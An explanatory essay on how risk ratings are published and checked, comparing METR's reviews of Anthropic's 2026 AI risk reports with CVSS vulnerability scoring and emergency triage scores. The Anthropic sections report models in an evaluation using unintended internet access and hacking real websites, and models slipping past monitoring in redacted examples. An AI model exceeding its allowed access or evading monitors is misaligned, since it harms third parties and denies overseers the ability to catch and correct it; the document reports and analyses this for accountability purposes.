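METR uses its own rubric to give each major claim three scores. Adequacy of information measures whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly. Analytical rigour measures whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether Anthropic is appropriately confident in it. Agreement measures whether METR believes the claim, given evidence from any source.

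| Anthropic's claim (shortened) | Rigour | Information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating R&D in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from automated R&D is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| The same would hold if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |
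| If Anthropic becomes less confident, its reports must become more thorough | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |

METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and that the risk was very low, but it was uncertain whether the lack of full automation established the low risk. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, research would not be fully automated but could still speed up enormously. METR also wanted an argument, which Anthropic had not given, for why AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields.

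METR accepted the "very low" risk rating mostly for reasons outside Anthropic's report. Its own tests had shown the limits of Opus 4.6, and the model had been in public use for months without a credible report of it automating any dangerous field. The rating stood even though METR found Anthropic's argument for it weak, much as Standard & Poor's kept its 2011 downgrade of the United States after the Treasury found an error in its figures. If METR had published a single overall score, it would have had to endorse that argument or dispute a conclusion it believed.

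The three scores are not fully separate, though. METR calls a problem "critical" only if it would make METR disagree with the report's main conclusion. METR says that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have marked some problems as critical if Anthropic could not supply it. The score for rigour therefore depends partly on whether METR already believes the conclusion for other reasons. This matters for a model that has never been released, because there are no months of public use to draw on as evidence.

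METR's review prompted changes. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March 2026, a draft on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April. In the original version, METR gave Anthropic a "significant issue" for information because of the miscounted answer. In the updated version, METR dropped that issue because it expected Anthropic to correct the sentence, and dropped a smaller one because it expected the company to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. METR tells readers to refer to the original, so the issues with Anthropic's first attempt remain on record.

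This is limited accountability. An outsider challenged a component of the rating and the company agreed to fix it, but the rating stayed the same, and rewording could not repair a survey that had the wrong options. The review also came late, as Anthropic already had Claude Mythos Preview by the time METR finished, a much stronger model that neither the report nor the review covered.

### What "low" meant in August

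Anthropic published its second report on 14 August 2026. The 186-page report covers the company's models up to 15 July, including "Model 2", a stronger model that Anthropic kept for internal use. The company raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". This is the risk that a model deliberately causes serious harm against its developer's wishes.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is more explicit than most developers' reports about how it reaches that word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through the argument claim by claim. Anthropic defines the risk as the expected catastrophic harm that safeguards fail to prevent. It divides misalignment into three types: known misalignment, severe unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour almost everywhere, and severe unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts.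 For each type:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm left unprevented

The total is the sum over the three types. This rubric is published, and Anthropic also publishes judgements that roughly correspond to the rubric's components. For example, Anthropic thinks severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to reduce the harm if it has.

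However, verbal ratings can't be multiplied. Suppose the probability and the share of harm left unprevented are both "low". If "low" means 10%, multiplying the two gives 1% of the potential harm. If it means 1%, the result is 0.01%, a hundred times less. Two readers could therefore accept all of Anthropic's judgements and still disagree about the size of the risk.

According to Mowshowitz, the claims added up to "very low", and Anthropic then chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain. Anthropic was unusually open about this override, disclosing both the original result and the change. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz describes one of Anthropic's own, an evaluation in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked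 real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. This delay counts against a safety argument that depends on noticing when models misbehave.

So the new rating meant roughly that Anthropic still calculated the risk as very low but trusted the calculation less. A reader who saw only the two labels would probably think Anthropic had found more danger. Anthropic used one label for both the size of the risk and its confidence in the estimate, while METR scores the two separately.

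Publishing the components also let Mowshowitz check how they combine into the overall rating. One of Anthropic's claims is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a sabotaged model, is "low". Mowshowitz points out that the overall risk then can't be lower than "low", whatever the other claims add up to. On this reading, the cautious override made no difference, which nobody could have spotted from the overall rating alone.

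The label for automated R&D is harder to follow. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, reported that the label "stays at" low, but with less conviction because Anthropic's best tests of the relevant tasks could no longer measure improvement. In February, however, Anthropic had called the risk "low" in one passage and "very low" in another, and METR had reviewed both claims. The August rating was therefore either unchanged or one step worse, depending on which February passage it is compared with.

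METR reviewed the misalignment section in October, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

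They also found that the redactions had made Anthropic look better. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This does not show that Anthropic made the redactions to look better, since an account of how a model slipped past a monitor could also help an attacker. But a reader of the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much, and only someone who had seen both versions could have known that.

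### Less than two, or about two

Anthropic also has a numerical threshold for automated R&D. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the version that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects capabilities overall to progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and if the speed-up is plausibly due to AI doing the research rather than to more computing power. This partly answers METR's objection in the spring that research could speed up dangerously without being fully automated.

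The figure of two is easy to confuse with estimates of how much faster individual staff work. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That does not make the company's research 12 times faster, or its models 12 times better each year, because experiments still have to wait for computers and many of them fail. In July, a note by METR (2026) discussed Anthropic's earlier statement that the overall speed-up was "well short of" two. Its author thought researchers could still be more than twice as productive, and guessed that they would have to be about 3.5 times as productive for overall R&D to double in speed.

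In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

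Anthropic's best estimate was 1.97, with a margin of error that extended above two. Its public statement that the figure was below two was true as a summary of that estimate, but it would have been equally true if the estimate had been 1.2, when nobody would have had much reason to worry. Readers knew the threshold and which side of it the company thought it was on, but not how close it was or how unsure the company was.

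Anthropic's position has some merit, since it thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, and any rule needs a cutoff. But METR describes this threshold as an early warning, and a warning that waits for the best estimate to cross the threshold may come late. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule High out. Under that standard, Anthropic would have had to treat its threshold as crossed in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

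Anthropic could have redacted the figure of 1.97 from that review but let METR publish it, so by November the company evidently did not think it too sensitive to print. The figure may have been more sensitive in August, but saying "close to two, and possibly above it" would have revealed nothing about how Anthropic trains its models.

### The November assessment

On the same day, METR published the results of a much larger investigation. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it involved the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for 11 weeks, with about 15 interviews and access to internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

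Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times as fast. They attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, but called that judgement very uncertain.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 it had risen at about 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval includes the threshold of two, so the index alone can't show which side of it the company was on. METR also analysed the data in other ways and got results from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa notes that most of these analyses fitted the data about equally well, and that a slow period at Anthropic before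 late 2025 may make the later rise look steeper than it was. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.

A reader who trusts one of these analyses most can adopt its answer, but the answers range from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR settled on a factor of about two partly because of evidence that the reader can't see.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could share their highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the material was confidential and could help rival developers speed up. METR also printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, similar to the list lawyers must hand over when they withhold documents in a lawsuit. The table shows readers where the argument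 depends on trust, although METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is better than most. If the danger is that AI progress is getting too fast, publishing methods for speeding it up adds to the danger. Those methods are also worth a great deal of money to competitors, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it had a commercial reason to withhold them as well. Outsiders can't tell which motive explains which redactions. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that McCandlish defended them on both safety and commercial grounds. METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

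Anthropic redacted some of the most important material. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that it removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from speeding up further. Other readers can therefore see METR's conclusion that it had found no clear bottleneck, but little of the reasoning behind it. Mowshowitz took METR to be implying that the redacted case was stronger than the public one, and thought the redactions were worth accepting to get the report at all.

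Full publication could have shown outsiders which piece of evidence people read differently, though it might not have ended the argument. METR's team was not unanimous, Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. With only the published material, outsiders can mostly argue about the benchmark index, which may not be what divided the people who had seen everything.

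Anthropic changed its public position within days. In the filing for its share offering, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 6 November, Cotra compared METR's report with the company's policy and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the investigation and had not seen the unredacted version. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

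METR's assessment may have prompted the change, but the dates alone don't prove it. Anthropic did not concede that it had crossed the threshold in July, and its policy allows it to treat the threshold as met on expectation alone. The setting may also have mattered, because investors can sue over misleading statements in a share filing, which gave Anthropic a stronger reason to be exact than it had in a voluntary risk report.

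### Private review and publication

Anthropic presents private access as a way to be accountable for evidence it won't publish. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it will give evaluators deep access and have them share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR evaluators have had access similar to an employee's since October 2026, and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

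Earlier reviews had weaker protection. Anthropic could have blocked METR's spring review of the R&D rating and its October review of the misalignment rating, but it redacted nothing from either. It removed a great deal from the November assessment, when METR had seen far more. METR's deeper access probably explains the difference, because a reviewer can publish less of its reasoning when its conclusions depend on more confidential information.

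Evidence about how fast a company's research is going is more valuable to competitors than most evidence about whether its agents are under control, so the company has more reason to redact it. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which studied whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape their developers' control, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where it said so.

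Access let METR's staff learn things they could not have learned from published reports. They could ask researchers what a number meant, and in an earlier review they had sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions about particular passages. They could also compare a redacted report with the full one, as METR had been able to do since its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Through this comparison, METR's October reviewers found that the public evidence on monitoring was too favorable, which they could not have discovered from the redacted report alone. The evidence also seems to have changed minds among those who saw it. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

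Publication lets people whom nobody selected as reviewers examine the ratings. Mowshowitz noticed that one of Anthropic's claims set a minimum for its misalignment rating, and Cotra compared METR's findings with the wording of the policy. Neither needed the company's permission or could have lost access by criticizing the result harshly. METR depends on Anthropic for access. Nothing in its reviews suggests that it went easy on the company, but if it ever did, the public would have trouble noticing, because hardly anyone else has seen the same evidence.

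The new arrangements may help with that. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with several other organisations. It wants evaluators to hold no equity in the companies they evaluate and not to depend on them financially. Financial independence is easier to believe of a donation-funded nonprofit than of Accenture, since Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building up evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

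If two evaluators rated the same unredacted evidence separately, they could publish how closely they agreed without publishing the evidence. Mowshowitz wants Congress to read the full assessment too, by subpoenaing it.

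## The Common Vulnerability Scoring System

Security teams have publicly rated software flaws for about twenty years, mostly with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). It scores each vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit, from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US-based nonprofit that supports security incident teams, has run CVSS since 2005. People have since proposed similar scores for flaws in AI systems.

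FIRST lets anyone use CVSS for free, provided that anyone who publishes a score also publishes its component scores, "so others can understand how the score was derived". AI developers rate their models under no such condition. The CVSS rubric is public, as are the base metrics for well over 100,000 cases, so researchers have been able to check how well raters agree and what kinds of mistakes they make.

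### Eight metrics and a formula

Version 3.1, from 2019, has eight base metrics. The rater picks a value for each, and most values have a fixed weight.

| Metric | What the rater decides | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How close the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
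| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether someone else has to do something, such as open a file | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the damage can cross the security boundary around the flawed component | Unchanged or changed, no weight |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much protected information the attacker can read | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
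| Integrity (I) | How much data the attacker can alter | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Availability (A) | How far the attacker can put the component out of action | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

The rater publishes these choices as a vector string, in which AV:N, for example, stands for "attack vector: network". If the attack vector is network, the complexity is low, the attacker needs no privileges and no help from a user, the scope is unchanged and all three kinds of harm are high, the vector describes a flaw that anyone on the internet can easily exploit, without a password or a victim's help, to take complete control of the component.

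If the scope is unchanged, the formula is:

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

score = exploitability + impact, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

A flaw with no impact scores 0. If the scope is changed, the weights for low and high privileges rise to 0.68 and 0.5, a longer formula replaces the usual one for impact, and the total increases by 8%. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and 9.0 or above are Critical.

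Because the formula is public, anyone can see the value judgements in it. It multiplies the four exploitability weights, so one obstacle for the attacker shrinks the whole term. But it adds exploitability to impact, so a severe impact can make up for an attack that is very hard to carry out. A flaw that gives complete control, but only to an administrator who has physical access to the machine, gets a colleague's help and waits for the right conditions, still scores 6.0. Someone who thinks nobody should worry about such a flaw can object to the rule of adding the two terms.

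### One flaw, three ratings

CVE-2022-36446 is a flaw in Webmin, a web-based tool for managing servers. (CVE numbers come from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of known flaws.) The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds scores to the catalogue's entries. Tenable's *CVE-2022-36446* (2022) and a page on another site, *CVE-2022-36446* (2022), both reproduce NVD's rating: a score of 9.8, with the metric values in the vector above. The sum works out as follows:

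exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44) ≈ 5.87

score = 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8 (Critical)

In *Who to Trust?*, a post for the security company VulnCheck, Baines objected that an attacker has to log in first. According to Wiz's *CVE-2022-36446*, the attacker needs an account with access to Webmin's module for software updates. If only "privileges required" changes, from none to high, its weight falls from 0.85 to 0.27 and exploitability falls to 1.23. The total is then 7.11, which rounds up to 7.2 and is rated High rather than Critical. A team that fixes critical flaws first would therefore leave this one until later.

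The correction is also debatable. FIRST defines high privileges as significant control, such as an administrator's, and low privileges as those of an ordinary user. If a company lets ordinary users install updates through Webmin, "low" might be the better choice, and the score would be 8.8. But the flaw is rated High either way, so the two sides could agree that NVD's label was wrong without settling that question.

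A third rating, in Cybersecurity Help's *#VU71290 Cross-site scripting in Webmin* (2023), is low. Cross-site scripting means getting malicious code to run in a victim's browser, in this case by tricking someone into following a link. The vector, in the newer version 4.0 format, includes no harm to Webmin itself, while NVD's includes the maximum. The official description may have contributed to this difference, because NVD's *CVE-2022-36446 Detail* (2022) says only that Webmin "lacks HTML escaping for a UI command", which sounds more like cross-site scripting than a way to take over a server. The vectors show that Cybersecurity Help was rating a different attack from the other two raters, which someone who saw only "critical", "high" and "low" could mistake for a difference in standards.

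The public vector let Baines, an outsider, find a probable mistake, but the objection doesn't seem to have changed NVD's score. Baines's post is undated, though the number of entries it counts suggests early 2023, and NVD's record still gave 9.8 after its last update, in November 2024. Baines may never have sent NIST a correction.

### Whether people choose the same metrics

FIRST intends CVSS scores not to depend on the scorer. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, tested this on people who use version 3.1 at work. They first asked three experienced raters, then another 18, which metrics cause arguments. They chose attack vector, user interaction and scope, partly because raters can judge these without knowing much about the software. In the winter of 2020–21, 196 users each scored four of eight vulnerabilities from short descriptions.

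| Metric and vulnerability | How the users split | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector, Google Chrome | About 70% network, 30% local | 0.33 |
| Attack vector, Adobe Acrobat | About 60% local, 40% network | 0.21 |
| Attack vector, banking apps | About 60% network, nearly 30% adjacent | 0.75 |
| User interaction, reflected cross-site scripting | 76% required | 0.25 |
| User interaction, stored cross-site scripting | 58% required | 0.02 |
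| Scope, five vulnerabilities | About 60% unchanged, 40% changed | 0.04 to 0.08 |

The last column is Finn's coefficient, which is interpreted like kappa but penalizes near misses less than distant ones. The banking apps score so well because "network" and "adjacent" are neighbouring values, so a disagreement between them counts as a near miss.

Most of these disagreements have an obvious source. The Acrobat flaw involves a malicious PDF, which usually arrives over the internet but does damage only when someone opens it on their computer. FIRST's published examples rate the Acrobat flaw "local" and a similar flaw in Chrome "network", because Chrome fetches the file. In stored cross-site scripting, the attacker plants code on a web page that runs for everyone who visits. FIRST counts visiting the page as user interaction, but 42% of participants did not. Almost everyone struggled with Scope,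 and one participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses."

Disagreements like these don't always change the severity label. With the other six metrics at their official values, the Acrobat flaw scores 7.8 if the rater chooses "local" for attack vector and "unchanged" for scope. Changing only the scope gives 8.6, and changing only the attack vector gives 8.8. All three scores are High. Changing both gives 9.6, which is Critical. Two raters can therefore publish the same label while disagreeing about how the attack works, and readers would see this only by comparing their vectors.

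Nine months later, Wunder and colleagues asked participants to rate two of the same vulnerabilities again, mixed with two new ones. Of the 59 who replied, 68% gave at least one of the repeated vulnerabilities a different severity label from before. Of the 118 repeated ratings, two per person, 51 changed (43%). Of those, 27 went up and 24 went down, so the raters had not become systematically stricter or more lenient.

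The study probably overstates how inconsistent everyday scoring is. The researchers chose metrics they expected to cause trouble, and participants had only a short description to work from. Participants also worked alone, whereas at their jobs about ten people usually take part in an assessment, and 55% said colleagues always or often review their scores. But several of the vulnerabilities in the study belong to the most common and dangerous types, so raters face these choices regularly.

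Raters with more years of CVSS experience were no closer to the official answers than those with fewer. Raters who said they consult the documentation while scoring did better, but about 30% of all raters had never read it, and the guidance on hard cases was scattered over three documents. Wunder and colleagues conclude that the problem lies mostly with the metrics and their documentation, not the raters, although all the personal factors they measured, including use of the documentation, explained only about 12% of the variation.

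Some raters also chose values to fit a score they had already decided on. The survey included two weaknesses that make other attacks easier but do no damage themselves. One participant arbitrarily chose "physical" as the attack vector to force the score down to Low. A reader might notice that choice, because an attacker doesn't need to touch a machine to exploit a weakness in its web traffic, but a more plausible choice would look like honest judgement. A rater could do the same with the invented rubric for AI models, where 70 combinations come out as Medium.

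All 196 participants had access to the same public rubric, and each produced a full vector. This made it possible to trace their disagreements to specific metrics, but it did not make them agree. Participants did not see one another's vectors, so the study can't rule out that seeing a colleague's choices would help them agree. It might well help with user interaction, where one rater could point another to the official example. With scope, a rater who learns that a colleague chose "changed" knows where they differ but still has no clear definition to settle the disagreement.

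### Identical descriptions with different scores

Zhang, Cai and colleagues studied the database itself in *The Flaw Within*, using 124,034 NVD entries published up to March 2023. They found 2,234 groups of entries with word-for-word identical descriptions, and scores differed within 528 of those groups, almost a quarter. Privileges required, the metric disputed in the Webmin case, differed most often, in 39% of the inconsistent groups. Scope, the worst metric in the survey, rarely differed.

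The two results are compatible. Wunder and colleagues left privileges out because they depend so much on the particular software. NIST's analysts, who wrote most of the scores in the database, may also share an office convention about scope that survey respondents don't have. If so, raters can agree on a vague metric once they share a way of reading it, even if it isn't the best one.

Some of the mismatches are mistakes. Two entries for Cisco products have the same text, which describes an attacker "persuading a user to click a crafted link". One vector lists user interaction as required. The other lists it as none, which can't be correct because the attack needs a user to click.

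But when flaws with the same description have different scores, the error can be in the description rather than the scores. The paper's main example is three flaws in HPE Data Protector, a backup program, that score 9.8, 7.5 and 5.5 although all three are described as letting a remote attacker run code. Zhang and colleagues read the original technical reports and found that the scores were right and two of the descriptions were wrong. One of the flaws only lets an attacker crash the program, and another requires access to the machine. Somebody had apparently copied the first description into all three entries. So the 528 groups are places to look for errors, and bad scores are probably less common among them than the raw count suggests.

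Baines also counted almost 25,000 flaws in the database that had two ratings, one from NIST and one from another organisation, often the company that made the software. The two ratings conflicted in 56% of these cases. For example, NIST rated one Microsoft flaw at 9.1, while Microsoft rated it at 7.5. NVD published both vectors but no reasons, so readers could see which metrics differed but not why.

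Baines then checked whose ratings were more reliable without rating anything again. Under FIRST's guidance, cross-site scripting always needs user interaction, so any such entry with "none" for that metric is wrong. NVD's main ratings, nearly all by NIST, had this error in 0.86% of cases, compared with 16.54% for ratings from other organisations. For cross-site request forgery, another web attack that needs a victim's help, the rates were 2.3% and 6.9%. VulnCheck sells corrected scores, so it has a reason to draw attention to errors, but anyone with the public data can repeat the count.

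No one could have found this pattern from the severity labels alone. Baines also traced the mistakes to 39 organisations. The mistake makes a flaw look worse, so the pattern isn't evidence that vendors understate their own flaws. A typical cross-site scripting flaw goes from 6.1 (Medium) to 7.2 (High) when the rater omits the user interaction that the attack requires. Carelessness explains that better than self-interest. A vendor who wanted its flaws to look less severe would do better to overstate the privileges an attacker needs, and no simple rule would catch that.

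### Where the weights come from

The formula has also been criticized. In its specification, FIRST doesn't justify giving network access a weight of 0.85 or including a term raised to the 15th power when the scope changes. Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University complained in 2018 that the formula had neither an empirical nor a theoretical justification. One of the critics' main objections is that "low" and "high" only give an order, while multiplying them assumes that the distance between them is known. *CVSS: Ubiquitous and Broken* adds that the scores don't correlate with which vulnerabilities attackers exploit. FIRST's answer to that last point is that CVSS measures severity, not risk, although 56% of the users Wunder and colleagues surveyed said they used it in assessing risk.

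FIRST explains how it arrived at the weights. Its CVSS committee wrote vectors for a set of real vulnerabilities and sorted them by severity using its own judgement. The consultancy Deloitte then adjusted the formula until it roughly reproduced those judgements, though a vulnerability the committee considered High could still score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3. The weights therefore summarise expert judgement, and FIRST did not publish the data others would need to repeat the exercise.

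The main reply was *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022), a NIST report that the 2018 critic helped to write. Twelve members of the CVSS committee compared pairs of the 66 vectors that cover 90% of NVD's entries, and judged which was more severe by their own opinion, not the official scores. The researchers merged the answers into one ranking by a voting rule, then looked for the scores closest to the official ones that fitted this ranking. The official scores differed from these by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most, and only one of the 66 vectors had the wrong severity label.

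Mell and colleagues accept that arithmetic on ordered categories is usually invalid and that FIRST created the formula in an opaque way. They argue that neither problem matters if people use the scores only to rank vulnerabilities, because the formula puts vulnerabilities in about the order that experts would. They say users can then treat the formula as an "opaque box".

This is a good answer to the charge that the weights are arbitrary, but a weaker one to someone who doubts the experts, because all 12 belong to the committee that maintains CVSS. The merged ranking also hides a fair amount of disagreement. On average, two experts gave different answers for 22.5% of the pairs and put the vectors in opposite orders for 14.4%. One expert repeated the exercise and contradicted the first attempt on 27.9% of the pairs. These differences arose even though the experts were comparing finished vectors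 and did not have to choose metrics, which is where the survey participants had trouble. No one has run the same test on the other 2,430 vectors that can produce a score above zero.

Still, publishing the formula led to something like accountability. Critics could challenge particular numbers, and people who maintain the system helped test it and published the result, including the unflattering parts.

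### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST released version 4.0 in 2023. It keeps the vector string but changes two of the three metrics that divided the survey participants. According to Sophos' *Prioritizing patching*, user interaction can now be none, passive or active. Opening an infected page counts as passive, and being talked into clicking a link counts as active, so the people who disagreed over stored cross-site scripting now have an option between "none" and "required". Version 4.0 also replaces scope with two sets of scores for confidentiality, integrity and availability, one for the vulnerable system and one for any other systems that the attack affects. Attack vector, the third metric, keeps its four values.

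The formula has changed too. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) describes a method in which experts compared 270 sets of metric combinations, so the scores depend more directly on expert rankings than they did under the old weights.

These changes match the weak points that Wunder and colleagues found, but their study is unlikely to have been the main reason for them. It appeared in final form after version 4.0 came out, although FIRST knew about the survey and had let the researchers use its calculator. People had also known about the problem for years. An earlier team left scope out of its test of raters because even the designers of CVSS argued about it. FIRST had already clarified the definitions of attack vector, privileges required and scope in version 3.1, according to SecurityWeek. The survey used that version, so the disagreements it found over attack vector and scope persisted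 despite the clearer definitions.

It is unclear whether raters agree more under version 4.0. The new value for user interaction should help with stored cross-site scripting, but it also gives raters a new distinction to disagree about, between passive and active interaction. Raters also still have to decide where one system ends and the next begins, which was the hard part of rating scope. Repeating the survey with the new metrics would show whether raters disagree less or just disagree about different things.

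### Fewer second ratings

Until April 2026, NIST scored every vulnerability itself, even when the submitting organisation had already supplied a score. NIST (2026) announced that from 15 April it would no longer do this routinely, calling the extra scores a duplication of effort. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were almost a third higher than a year earlier. Anyone can still email NIST to request a separate score for a particular vulnerability.

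The decision makes sense for an agency that added details to nearly 42,000 entries in 2025 and still fell behind. But Baines needed the duplicate scores to find that the two ratings conflicted more than half the time. For many new vulnerabilities, the only published score will now come from the organisation that submitted them, often the vendor, which usually knows the software best but also has the most to lose from a bad rating. The second rater made mistakes too, as with the Webmin score, but readers can see from even a mistaken second opinion that a rating is in doubt. Language models could perhaps supply second opinions more cheaply.

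A vector is useful even without a second rater, because it allows checks and adjustments that a "9.8" alone does not. A reader can recalculate the score, check each metric against the description, and run automatic tests like the one for cross-site scripting. The owner of a system can also adapt the rating using CVSS's optional environmental metrics. For example, a company that runs the vulnerable program with few privileges can lower the impact values and calculate a score for its own network.

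Readers can't tell from a vector how much the score depends on who did the scoring. "Scope: changed" looks as definite as "attack vector: network", although survey respondents split almost evenly on scope. Vectors also don't include the reasons for each choice. If NVD had required a sentence explaining why the Webmin attack needed no privileges, the analyst would probably have had to check whether the attacker must log in.

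The right to request a second score is useful only if someone notices that the first looks wrong. A published vector makes errors easier to notice when a metric conflicts with the vulnerability's description. But if a vendor writes both and omits the same fact from each, the vector will look correct and nobody will have a reason to request a second score.

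## Medical triage and priority scores

Hospitals rate patients to decide who needs help first, and they usually learn later what happened to each patient, so researchers can compare ratings with outcomes. With CVSS, researchers mostly have to compare a score with FIRST's definitions or with someone else's score. Medicine is therefore a better place to test whether publishing a rubric helps people detect bias.

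### A level and a total

Most US emergency departments sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5. The *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* gives the triage nurse four decision points:

- A: Does the patient need immediate lifesaving treatment? If so, the level is 1.
- B: Is this a high-risk situation, or is the patient newly confused or in severe pain or distress? If so, the level is 2.
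- C: How many kinds of resource will the patient need? Two or more means level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5. Two blood tests count as one resource, but a blood test and an X-ray count as two.
- D: Are any vital signs dangerous, such as an adult pulse above 100? If so, the nurse reconsiders the level.

The triage level doesn't show how the nurse reached it. One patient may be at level 2 because of confusion and another because of severe pain. Levels 3 to 5 depend on the nurse's forecast of what the doctors will order, which the level only partly preserves. The handbook warns that colleagues sometimes press nurses to downgrade patients when the department is crowded. Such a downgrade would be an override that nobody could detect from the level alone.

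The UK's National Early Warning Score, now in its second version (NEWS2), works more like CVSS. Staff give each vital sign up to 3 points, add 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen, and write the results on a chart. The points come from a public table, the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017). Two invented patients, Ellen and Frank, both have a total of 3:

| Sign | Ellen | Points | Frank | Points |
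|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 16 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Oxygen saturation | 97% | 0 | 95% | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | No | 0 | No | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 130 | 0 | 125 | 0 |
| Pulse | 80 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Newly confused | 3 | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 37.0°C | 0 | 38.5°C | 1 |
| Total | | 3 | | 3 |

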